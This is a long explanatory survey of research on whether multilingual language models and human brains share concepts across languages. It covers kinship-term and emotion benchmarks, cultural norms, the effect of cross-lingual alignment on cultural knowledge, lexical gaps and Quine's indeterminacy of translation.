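If a multilingual model gives a word and its translation the same embedding, an encoding model predicts the same response to both. It can capture what the two responses share, but not how they differ. Prediction across languages can therefore succeed even if the language-specific part of the response is large. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation, and the rest could be noise, differences between speakers or anything else the model misses.

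The brain studies are not strictly circular despite this, because brain activity is measured independently of the model. If Korean and Spanish speakers responded to meaning in unrelated ways, predictions would not carry over from one group to the other with any embeddings. The bias affects the estimate of how much the groups share, but not the finding that they share something. The problem is more serious for the neighbourhood studies, which have no independent measurement of people. Communities with similar cultures may match better partly because they write about similar subjects, which reflect something about their culture but not necessarily how their members organise concepts.

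The studies avoid these problems to different degrees:

| | needs a language model | guarantees common content |
|---|---|---|
| shared words in dictionaries (Youn, Jackson) | no | no text, but a fixed list of concepts |
| neighbourhoods of words (Thompson, Lewis) | yes | no |
| English and Russian listeners (Honey) | no | yes |
| *The Little Prince* (Zada) | yes, separate ones | yes |
| English data applied to nine new languages (de Varda) | yes, multilingual ones | no |
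| English-Spanish bilinguals (*Cell*) | only for some comparisons | yes, in the matched material |

Neither a language model nor a common story is likely to explain all the agreement between brains, because Honey and colleagues' result can't come from a language model, and the result of de Varda and colleagues' second experiment can't come from a common story. The dictionaries add evidence that involves neither models nor stories. People in unrelated communities tend to use one word for similar things, and when they name emotions they separate pleasant ones from unpleasant ones.

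The evidence that withstands these objections mostly shows coarse agreement between speakers of different languages, in broad groups of concepts and in responses to the general content of a story. The evidence for finer agreement is much weaker, and several studies that looked for differences found them, in the grouping of emotions, in the semantic neighbourhoods of ordinary words and in the brains of English-Chinese bilinguals. In a stronger test of shared concepts, researchers would scan monolingual speakers while they listened to unrelated texts in their own languages. Each group would also judge how similar pairs of concepts are, and researchers would use those judgements instead of a model's embeddings to compare patterns of brain activity. If Korean speakers' judgements predicted Spanish speakers' brain activity as well as Spanish speakers' judgements did, neither a translated story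 nor a multilingual model could explain the agreement.

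## Where do models fail on concepts that belong to one culture?

Language models often get the finer differences between cultures wrong, even in languages they write fluently. Researchers have documented such errors with emotions, everyday customs and words for relatives.

### Words for relatives

English speakers call five different relatives "uncle". Hindi speakers have a separate word for each, and distinguish a father's elder brother, "tau", from his younger brother, "chacha". Korean speakers make the same five distinctions, while Tamil speakers can use "mama" for three of these relatives:

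| | Hindi | Tamil | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| father's elder brother | tau | periyappa | keun-abeoji |
| father's younger brother | chacha | chithappa | samchon |
| mother's brother | mama | mama, maaman | oe-samchon |
| father's sister's husband | phupha | mama, attan | gomobu |
| mother's sister's husband | mausa | mama, chithappa | imobu |

Hindi has several words for "uncle", so a translator who reads only "my uncle" can't tell which one to use. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested whether models use the right word when the prompt does specify the relative. They asked five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to people such as "my father's elder brother". Each model made six attempts at each of 25 relationships in each language. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted term in the language's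 own script.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for single languages follow from the numbers of failures that Pardasani and Singh report.

| | Hindi | Tamil | Korean | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 77.2 | 72.29 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 48.8 | 48.70 |
| Sarvam-M | 45.3 | 46.7 | 30.2 | 40.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.3 | 31.3 | 42.0 | 35.06 |
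| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.3 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 24.24 |

Llama scored zero in Korean because it wrote all its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, usually with English explanations, so the program could not find a Korean term in any of them. The score therefore doesn't show that Llama had never learned the words. In Hindi and Tamil, it did better than GPT-OSS-120B.

About half of the wrong answers contained a different kinship term. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used "dadiji" (father's mother) for a mother's mother. In Hindi, its accuracy was 90 percentage points higher for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. For GLM-5.1, the difference was 3.3 points. The average difference across the five models was 43.3 points in Hindi and 4.0 in Korean. In Tamil, four of the five pairs of relatives compared have the same word on both sides of the family. The models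 still scored 9.2 points higher for the father's side, so a difference of that size can arise from chance or from the scoring.

Relatives by marriage were among the hardest. Across all models and languages, only 4.4 per cent of the answers for a husband's sister's husband were correct, and 6.7 per cent for a younger sister's husband. An elder brother's wife was much easier, at 58.3 per cent.

Pardasani and Singh also gave two of the models a multiple-choice version. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from four options in 90.67 per cent of cases but produced it in only 36.00 per cent of its attempts at the same relationships. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 77.92 and 24.24 per cent. Pardasani and Singh treat the gap as a difference between two test formats. They warn against reading it as proof that the models know the words but fail to use them, because the options display the right word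 and the model does not have to spell it.

Their published examples support this caution. In the Tamil question about a father's younger brother, all three wrong options were words for women, so a model could answer correctly without distinguishing younger from elder brothers. GPT-OSS-120B still chose the word for a husband's sister. The Hindi version was a better test because the options included "tau" (a father's elder brother), and both models correctly chose "chacha".

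The writing test counts valid regional terms as wrong if they are missing from its list, and it accepts a message that uses the right term only in an explanation. These flaws make the exact scores uncertain, but they can hardly explain why models tested against the same list scored anywhere from 24 to 72 per cent.

### Emotions

Emotion words are harder to test because there is no family tree to check them against. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) compared the embeddings of 271 emotions in four languages. For each emotion, they correlated its distances to the other emotions in two models, much as in the earlier example of "milk". The models were XLM-RoBERTa, which is multilingual, and one monolingual model for each language.

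| | same language, monolingual and multilingual model | compared with English, monolingual models | compared with English, inside the multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The multilingual model arranged English emotions much as the English model did, and it arranged other languages' emotions more like the English ones than the monolingual models did. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that training on many languages pulls emotion words towards English. The results fit that conclusion, but the low similarity scores between monolingual models may overstate how much the languages differ. The models were trained on different texts, and the researchers machine-translated the emotions from an English list. The 271 emotions became only 210 different ones in Chinese, so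 some distinctions were lost before any model processed them.

Psychologists have documented that Americans tend to express pride more openly than Japanese people do, while shame is more common and more acceptable in Japan. In the embeddings tested, pride was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and shame slightly less pleasant, as expected. But pride should also have been more intense in English, and it was not. GPT-3 showed no consistent difference between English and Japanese in the probabilities it gave to sentences such as "I feel proud" and "I feel ashamed" after situations such as receiving an award in front of colleagues.

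In one study, eight volunteers rated answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 19 questions about feelings. They found the answers less appropriate for Chinese and Japanese culture when the questions were in Chinese or Japanese than when they were in English with a phrase such as "You live in Japan". When asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 called it "a fun and exciting experience". The study's translation of this answer includes "facing off against a friend", so GPT-4 may have thought the question was about a game.

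These models are now obsolete, and the test that Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, ran on somewhat newer ones is much larger. It has 400 questions of the form "How would you feel if...?", none of which names an emotion. For each question, at least five people in each of six countries chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the most common choice became the correct answer for that country. The models had to predict it. These are the percentages of correct predictions when the prompt named the country:

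| | GPT-4, English prompt | GPT-4, local language | best of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | – | 65 |
| Mexico | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 48 | 61 |
| Ethiopia | 54 | 29 | 54 |
| Germany | 51 | 50 | 72 |
| India | 40 | 40 | 41 |

Belay and colleagues infer from the low scores for Ethiopia and India that models were trained on too little data about these cultures. For Ethiopia, much of the problem seems to be the language, since GPT-4's accuracy nearly halved when the prompt was in Amharic.

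The German scores show how hard it is to interpret such a test. The correct answer was "neutral" for 87 per cent of the questions in Germany, 58 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 50.5 per cent in the United States. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore score higher than every model for Germany, and higher than GPT-4 for the Emirates. "Neutral" was the most common German answer even for a scenario in which parents arrange their child's marriage without asking the child. The German annotators may have felt nothing, or they may have been reluctant to choose an emotion for an imagined event.

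GPT-4's answers also varied too little from country to country. In six of the seven examples that Belay and colleagues print, it predicted the same emotion for all six countries. It predicted anger about the arranged marriage in every country, but annotators chose anger only in the United States and the Emirates. It also predicted guilt about not tipping a waiter in every country, though annotators in Germany and the Emirates were neutral.

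In *CULEMO*'s tables, naming the country in a local-language prompt changed GPT-4's accuracy by at most five points. The paper's text reports a gain of 21 points in Hindi, but the tables show a fall from 41 to 40 per cent. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that stating the cultural context helped significantly, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

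In a more recent test, Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about "malu", an emotion usually translated as "shame" or "embarrassment". Barkin wrote in The Jakarta Post in April 2026 that people may feel malu when they speak out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. Malu is partly a private feeling, but it is also an awareness of one's place among other people, which Indonesians cultivate.

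When Barkin asked for a definition of "malu", the models mentioned its social side. But when a question used the word to describe a situation, all three treated it as a personal feeling. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. A model may therefore define a concept accurately but fail to apply it. The newspaper article gives no scores or model versions, so the result is an expert's observation and can't show how often the problem occurs.

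### Everyday life

Barkin found something similar with "pendidikan" (education). The models' answers concentrated on personal development, critical thinking and preparation for work, and largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian educational traditions have emphasised. Barkin also asked about "gotong royong", a tradition of mutual help in a community, but does not describe those answers in the newspaper article. The full study is *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*, according to the University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches. In the newspaper article, Barkin compares the answers on education with the work of scholars rather than the views of Indonesians today, many of whom may also want schools to prepare their children for work.

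Models do much better when everyday knowledge has a short, factual answer. BLEnD, a widely used test, has about 52,600 questions and answers from 16 countries or regions. Native speakers wrote the questions, which cover food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, according to *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026). In a 2026 competition based on BLEnD, some questions required a short answer in the local language. Others were multiple-choice questions in English, with four options from different countries or regions, as *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) explains.

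*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 answered about 97 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly for Britain, 95 for the United States, 80 for Azerbaijan and 77 for Ethiopia. The best system in the competition scored 98.51 per cent overall and above 96 per cent for Ethiopia. By this measure, the gap between well-known and less-known cultures has almost closed.

BLEnD is an easy test of culture-specific concepts. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) explains that a question about Spain can serve as a template for other countries, with only the country's name changed. Such a question has to make sense in every country, so it can test what people eat at a festival but is unlikely to test a concept like "malu", which has no counterpart in most of them. The scoring can also be generous. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a short answer counts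 as correct if it contains any of the annotators' answers, so a model could score higher by mentioning several possibilities.

Norms of behaviour are a harder case because people rarely write them down. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated, from −2.5 to 2.5, how appropriate 15 behaviours (such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper) are in each of ten situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating.

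They measured two kinds of error. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and 1, and a model estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The order is right and the correlation is 1, but the differences are only 0.4 times their real size. If the model instead estimates 0.4, −0.4 and 0, the differences are just as small and the correlation falls to −0.5. Averaged over all 150 scenarios, the results were:

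| | size of differences (1 is correct) | correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models made societies look about twice as similar as they are, and were often wrong about which societies are stricter. Within one society, their ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey's did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings can't alone explain why the societies looked so similar.

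The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. They did best on behaviours that participants often said a critic would find vulgar. Across the 15 behaviours, the frequency of this answer had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, but 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

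Prompts in the local language raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. The language of a prompt also doesn't specify which society is meant. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference in English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second closest. These ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. The default was therefore each model's own picture of American norms.

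The survey's participants were not representative, and on average 70 per cent were students. This probably matters little here. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the correlation was only 0.30, up from 0.28 for the general prompt.

Models also misread polite hints. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tested indirect requests, in which speakers hint at what they want, together with pictures of the situation. Models often took Korean requests for remarks because they missed conventions about food, group life or differences between generations. Such errors were relatively rare in English. Even HyperCLOVA, a model specialised in Korean, only occasionally recovered the intended request.

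### Names that pass for cultural understanding

A model can seem to understand a culture because it uses the right names. In BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, a model may recognise which of four dishes has an Ethiopian name without knowing when people eat it. The same problem arises when researchers judge what models write.

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-4, write stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Other models picked out culturally specific details, such as apple pie, coq au vin or Sichuan cuisine, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each detail was to the cultures associated with the three languages. On average, the details were rated most relevant to the culture of the language the model was writing in. This looks like cultural understanding, although Claude's ratings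 agreed only moderately with human readers' ratings.

Feng and colleagues then checked how much of the difference between languages depended on wording and names. They trained a program to guess from each detail which language the text had been in:

| what the program received | correct guesses |
|---|---|
| the original wording | 99.1% |
| an English translation | 72.1% |
| an English translation with names removed | 55.8% |
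| (guessing at random) | 33.3% |

The first figure is unsurprising, because Chinese characters identify the language. The fall from 72.1 to 55.8 per cent is more informative. A story looked French partly because its people and places had French names, which a model can insert into a story that could happen anywhere. But the program also removed the names of festivals and institutions, which are part of a culture, so the last figure, though still well above chance, may understate how much real cultural content the details had.

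Only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news items contained a detail specific enough to count. Feng and colleagues did not measure how many such details they missed, so the true share may be higher.

Surface cues can be hard to remove. In the same study, a program predicted whether a story's main character was female or male. Deleting names and words such as "she" made the program much less accurate in English and Chinese, but made little difference in French, where grammatical agreement still reveals a character's gender.

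### Which concepts fail, and do newer models do better?

Models do best on questions with short factual answers, such as what people eat at a festival, and fairly well on norms about kissing and flirting. They do badly on terms for many relatives by marriage, norms for ordinary behaviour, and emotions that depend on a person's place in a group. Performance also depends on the task. GPT-OSS-120B was far better at choosing a kinship term than at writing one, and Barkin's models were better at defining "malu" than at giving advice about it. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model will use a concept properly in conversation.

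These failures are compatible with a shared conceptual space, since "tau" and "chacha" should be close together in any sensible arrangement of meanings. Confusing them would have little effect on a comparison of whole vocabularies, but it would make a wedding invitation wrong.

Some evidence suggests that newer models do better with kinship. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, the newest of the five models, had the highest scores, and Llama-3.3-70B, the oldest, had the lowest. But the models also differ in size and developer, and Llama came last only because of its Korean script. On everyday norms, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, although their different reasoning settings make the comparison uncertain. The emotion scores in *CULEMO* all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Eriksson and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.1, so their results don't show whether the latest models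 know more about how people in 90 societies behave.

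## Do the failures come from missing data or from missing equivalents?

A model that treats the Indonesian "malu" as private embarrassment may have read too little Indonesian. It may instead know how Indonesians use the word but answer as if an American had asked. Or English may have nothing that corresponds to "malu", so that part of the concept gets lost in a space shared with English. The three explanations predict different things:

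| | too little text | pull towards English | no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect of more text by native speakers | errors fall | errors fall only if English dominates less | errors in translation remain |
| effect of naming the country | small | large | small |
| typical wrong answer | varies | the American or British answer | the nearest English word, with distinctions lost |
| where errors are most common | languages and cultures with little text | questions whose local and English answers differ | particular concepts, even in languages with plenty of text |

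The same error can have more than one cause. A missing equivalent can explain why a translation loses a concept, but it can't by itself explain mistakes within one language. A model that has learned "malu" from Indonesian text can use the word in Indonesian without any English equivalent, unless a conceptual space shaped by English distorts its meaning.

### Too little text

A model may fail a question in Telugu because it has read too little Telugu to understand the question, or too little about the lives of Telugu speakers to know the answer. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes, using about 80 models and 13 languages. They used regional benchmarks for multiple-choice questions that need local knowledge, added general questions that don't, and asked both kinds in English and in the local language.

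Some questions are harder than others, so they didn't compare percentages directly. They gave each question a difficulty b, and each model an ability θ for every combination of question type and language. They then fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When b is 0, a model with an ability of 1.0 has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance. Suppose a model's ability on general questions is 1.0 in English and 0.2 in Telugu, while its ability on local questions is 0.5 in English and 0.4 in Telugu. Telugu is then 0.8 behind English on general questions but only 0.1 behind on local ones. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between these two figures, 0.7, the knowledge gap, and interpret it as better access to local knowledge through the local language.

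| languages, from least to most text | local language minus English, general questions | local language minus English, local questions | knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

On general questions, models almost always did better in English than in the local language, but the difference was smaller for languages with more text. The knowledge gap was positive in 98 per cent of model-language combinations and showed no clear relation to the amount of text.

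Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak answers in a local language come largely from poor command of the language and much less from missing cultural knowledge. Their results support the claim about language better than the claim about cultural knowledge. The knowledge gap compares two languages within one model, so a model with little knowledge of Nepal in either language can still have a positive gap. Translation may also inflate the gap. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language, so each kind may have lost some meaning when translated, although native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions.

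More local text seems to help. Five models, each with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, answered local questions better in that language than in English. Compared with general models, their knowledge gap was larger for Greek and Polish but slightly smaller for Persian and Arabic. *MSQA* (2026) reports a similar benefit from native and regional text in French, though the models it compares also differ in design. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that further training of an existing model is about as cost-efficient as training a new one for improving understanding of Japanese culture.

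The origin of the text matters too. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), small models trained on machine-translated text did poorly on tasks that need cultural nuance, such as recognising toxic language. A model can learn German from a page translated from English, but the page may describe American life.

### A pull towards English

A shortage of text can't easily explain why a model gets worse at cultural questions when developers bring its languages closer together. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this effect in a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, using Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They tried four methods:

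- Training on translated instructions: the model learned from 6,000 English instructions and answers, machine-translated into the six languages.
- Matching middle layers: the model also learned to give a sentence and its translation similar states at layer 24 of 48.
- Preference training: the model learned to prefer an answer in the language of the question to the same answer in another language.
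- Steering towards English: the model had no extra training, but the researchers added a vector at layer 20 that pointed from the states for another language to those for English.

The general-knowledge questions were academic ones that have the same answer everywhere. The cultural questions were multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, the test of everyday life, with the name of the country removed, so a question in Greek about a typical school lunch called for the Greek answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the six languages.

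| | general knowledge | cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 58.86 | 47.64 |
| steering towards English | 59.14 | 47.04 |
| translated instructions | 59.74 | 46.90 |
| preference training | 60.79 | 44.28 |
| matching middle layers | 61.18 | 44.95 |

Every method improved general knowledge and reduced culturally appropriate answers, and the two with the largest gains also had the largest losses.

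To see whether the training had erased local answers or only made the model less likely to choose them, Han and colleagues tried to steer it back. For 100 questions in each language, they compared the model's states with and without the name of the country:

v = average of [h(question with country) − h(question without country)]

They then added twice this vector to the model's states as it answered other questions. At layer 28, this raised the cultural score of the model trained on translated instructions from 46.90 to 54.53, and that of the preference-trained model from 44.28 to 51.86. A vector computed from 100 questions can't contain the answers to about 20,000 others, so many of those answers must still have been in the model. The recovery therefore suggests that training suppressed the answers more than it erased them.

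However, the steering didn't specifically repair the damage, because the original model gained just as much, rising from 47.64 to 55.27. The preference-trained model was 3.4 points behind it both before and after steering. The vector seems to supply a hint about the country that all the models can use. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural detail is permanently lost. The remaining gap is consistent with that, but another steering method might recover more.

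The choice of layer made a large difference. At layer 20, the same method raised the cultural score of the model trained on translated instructions to only 48.12. At layer 28, the vector towards local answers was nearly perpendicular to the vector towards English, so the two interfere little there. When the researchers steered towards English at layer 20 and towards local answers at layer 28, this model scored 60.07 on general knowledge and 54.37 on cultural knowledge. A single model can therefore improve on both, at least compared with no steering.

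The wrong answers also leaned towards English-speaking countries. About 40 per cent of the cultural questions included an option associated with the United States or Britain, and the models chose it more often as training brought their languages closer together. Even the original model, with steering, chose it 30.2 per cent of the time. If this model got about 55 per cent of these questions right, as it did overall, and its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would have chosen the American or British one only 15 per cent of the time. The gap fits a pull towards English, which the earlier evidence of English-leaning middle layers also suggests. But a model that hasn't learned the local answer may guess the one that appeared most often in its training data.

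Greater consistency between languages doesn't always harm cultural knowledge. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to rank possible answers in the same order in every language. They then tested the models on questions whose answers should differ, as advice on restaurant tipping does between the United States and Japan. For one model, accuracy rose from 56 to 56.5 per cent in Chinese and from 15.8 to 17.5 per cent in Persian. But when models wrote their own answers to BLEnD questions, accuracy in languages other than English sometimes fell, by up to 4.28 points.

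But this training had little effect outside the tests it used. Consistency rose by 6 to 20 points on those tests but by less than 5 on the cultural questions with a fixed list of answers. Consistency may be harmless to cultural knowledge, or the training may have changed the answers to cultural questions too little to show any harm. The methods that Han and colleagues tested changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

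A pull towards English can't fully explain the failures either. Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every prompt, and the models still made societies look about twice as similar as they are. If the models were merely defaulting to American answers, naming another society should have largely solved the problem.

### Concepts as clouds of uses

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some concepts have no faithful match in another language. They represent a concept by a cloud of points instead of a single point. To build the cloud, one collects sentences that contain an expression and computes its embedding in each of them. A map τ from the Mandarin cloud to the English cloud must then meet two conditions:

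1. The centres match: ‖τ(μ_A) − μ_B‖ < ε, where μ_A and μ_B are the average points of the clouds.
2. The inner neighbourhoods match: when τ moves the uses into the English cloud, the order of each use's neighbours changes by less than δ on average.

If no map meets both conditions, Hsieh and Lian call the pair unalignable at these tolerances. Their main example is "xīn kǔ le", which Mandarin speakers use to acknowledge somebody's effort. A manager can say it to an employee, colleagues can say it to each other, people can say it when someone provides a service, and anyone can say it ironically. Suppose these uses lie on a line, and a translator renders all of them as "good job":

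| use of "xīn kǔ le" | position in Mandarin | position as "good job" |
|---|---|---|
| manager to employee | 0 | 4 |
| between colleagues | 2 | 4 |
| in a service encounter | 5 | 4 |
| ironic | 9 | 4 |

Both columns average 4, so the centres match. But in Mandarin the manager's use has a first, second and third nearest neighbour, while in English all three are equally near and share rank 2. The ranks change by an average of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and the result is the same for the other three uses. This exceeds the δ of 0.5, so the map fails. It would still get full marks on a test with "good job" as the only reference translation, and Hsieh and Lian are right that such tests miss this kind of error.

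The example shows that "good job" is a poor translation of all four uses, but not that English can't express them. An English speaker could say "good work today" to an employee, "long day, wasn't it?" to a colleague, "thanks for coming out" to a plumber and "poor you" to someone who has done nothing. If these phrases lie in the same order as the Mandarin uses, a map that sends each use to its own phrase can meet both conditions. Hsieh and Lian define unalignability for a pair of expressions, but they extend it too quickly to concepts and whole languages.

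The definition also requires τ to map every Mandarin use to an actual English use. If τ could send points anywhere in the space, it could shift the whole Mandarin cloud until its centre matched that of the English cloud. Every point would keep its neighbours, so no pair would ever be unalignable. Whether a pair fails therefore depends on which uses the English cloud contains. Hsieh and Lian illustrate "xīn kǔ le" and "good job" with invented points and have not measured the real clouds. English speakers also use "good job" ironically, so its cloud is unlikely to be as flat as in the illustration.

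Another of their examples is the Mandarin "qíng", which once meant mainly "circumstances" and now means "feeling". English has a word for each meaning, so this case too may show only that no single English word covers both.

Most of their evidence concerns whole languages instead of particular concepts:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences in each of 204 languages. Language family and the amount of available text both predicted quality, while the writing system did not. But families also differ in how much text they have.
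- On puzzles from linguistics competitions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for Indo-European languages and 0.29 for Papuan ones. Hsieh and Lian suggest that distance from familiar languages may play a part. However, the highest score was 0.70, for languages with no known relatives, which fits this idea poorly.
- Nine models learned to translate Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. Limiting part of the training to the neurons most specific to Yami brought no clear benefit over choosing neurons at random. Hsieh and Lian suggest that models can encode a regularity without being able to use it. But how much a language's activity resembled that of Yami depended strongly on how much text the language had, with a correlation of 0.88.

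Hsieh and Lian present this evidence as preliminary and grant that it doesn't settle whether more data would help. Their claim is also narrower than the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate in general, because they expect the problem only for certain kinds of expression, such as honorifics.

### A missing word or a missing concept?

A language has a lexical gap when it lacks a single word for a concept. English has no word for the Hindi "tau", but "father's elder brother" means the same thing. The kinship test described earlier used such phrases in its prompts, so the models failed even when they were given an equivalent. In a conceptual gap, speakers lack the concept itself, and a short phrase can't supply it. "Malu" may be an example. English speakers know the feeling of embarrassment in front of older relatives, but many would not think of it as something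 to cultivate.

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, looked for Korean and English emotion words with no single-word equivalent in the other language, even if a phrase can express them. They put each adjective in the sentence "I am X" and computed its embedding with models trained only on Korean and English. They then found its nearest neighbour in the other language using CSLS, the similarity score that corrects for hubs. A gap word's nearest neighbour should be farther away than that of a word with a good translation.

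They varied the model, the layer, the sample of words and the way of matching the languages, which gave 4,000 embedding spaces in each direction. Gap words had less similar neighbours than ordinary words in 94 per cent of the spaces from Korean to English and 97 per cent of those from English to Korean. A classifier that combined the scores from several spaces ranked a random gap word above a random ordinary word 81 per cent of the time for Korean and 76 per cent for English. It found 18 of 19 Korean gap words and 26 of 27 English ones, but also flagged words that have translations. It missed "lovesick" and a Korean word that can mean either "enraged" or "in one's glory", only one of which is a gap.

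These results are evidence that the models haven't merged every Korean emotion with the closest English one. If they had, gap words would have neighbours as close as those of any other word. The results don't show whether any of the gaps is conceptual, because Jung and colleagues compared words only with other single words. A phrase might match a gap word as closely as "sad" matches its Korean translation.

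Many sentences are hard to translate for reasons unrelated to concepts. In *Translating the Untranslatable*, Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish 13 sources of difficulty, including puns, alliteration and word order. They also distinguish two kinds of lexical gap. English has no word for the Spanish "sobremesa", the time people spend talking after a meal. It does have a word for "uncle", but the several Chinese words are more specific.

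They used GPT-4o to write 2,600 Spanish and Japanese sentences with such difficulties and to translate each one into English in seven ways. Bilingual readers then ranked the translations of a sample. Overall, they preferred translations with an added explanation, such as "They enjoyed a long sobremesa" followed by a note on the custom. Keeping the foreign word without a note was the least popular strategy on average. This suggests that a translator can often work around a missing word. The readers already knew both languages, though, so they could judge whether an explanation was accurate but not whether it would teach the concept to someone who lacked it.

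### Observations that would decide

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same Indonesian text, adding a large amount of English for one of them. Researchers would ask both models to judge situations that involve "malu" and others that involve an ordinary word such as "lapar" (hungry), then repeat the experiment with more Indonesian text. Both models would need enough parameters that adding English would not make the second model learn Indonesian less well.

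- If both models fail on "malu" and improve with more text, the cause is a shortage of text.
- If only the model with English fails, and it fails more on "malu" than on "lapar", the cause is a pull towards English.
- If both use "malu" correctly in Indonesian but the model with English can't convey it in translation, the problem is a missing counterpart.

Hsieh and Lian propose another test that nobody has run. They predict that models will translate informal language between English and Mandarin worse than formal language, although both languages have plenty of informal text. A shortage of text could not easily explain such a difference. But informal sentences are often ambiguous out of context, so a fairer test would compare informal expressions that have a close equivalent in the other language with ones that don't.

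To distinguish lexical gaps from conceptual ones, researchers need to test people as well as models. They could give English speakers who know no Korean a short description of a Korean emotion, then ask which of several new situations would cause it. If they chose the same situations as Korean speakers, English would lack only the word. If they still chose differently after a long explanation with many examples, the gap would probably be conceptual, and a model that matched the Korean word to an English phrase would make similar mistakes.

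## Does the same structure mean the same concepts?

Most of the evidence so far concerns structure, that is, which words or sentences are close together in a model or a brain. Long before anyone matched two language models, philosophers argued about whether speakers of two languages mean the same things by their words if those words are related to one another in the same way.

### Rabbits and stages of rabbits

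In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and has no interpreter or related language to help. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" in various situations. If speakers agree when they see a rabbit and disagree when they don't, the guess seems right.

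But whenever people see a rabbit, they also see a part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could apply to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first has to translate the native expression for "is the same as". Two translation manuals could differ on both points:

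| native expression | rabbit manual | stage manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| the phrase for comparing two gavagais | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |

Suppose the linguist points at one rabbit twice, a minute apart, and the speaker says that the phrase applies. Under the rabbit manual, the answer means that this is one rabbit, while under the stage manual it means that these are two stages of one animal. Both statements are true, and both would be false of two different rabbits, so the answers can't show which manual is right.

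Quine held that whole translation manuals can each fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still translate many sentences in ways that are not even roughly equivalent. In his view, there is then no fact about which manual is correct. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes the rabbit case as the basis of Quine's "argument from below" for the claim that there is no fact of the matter about reference.

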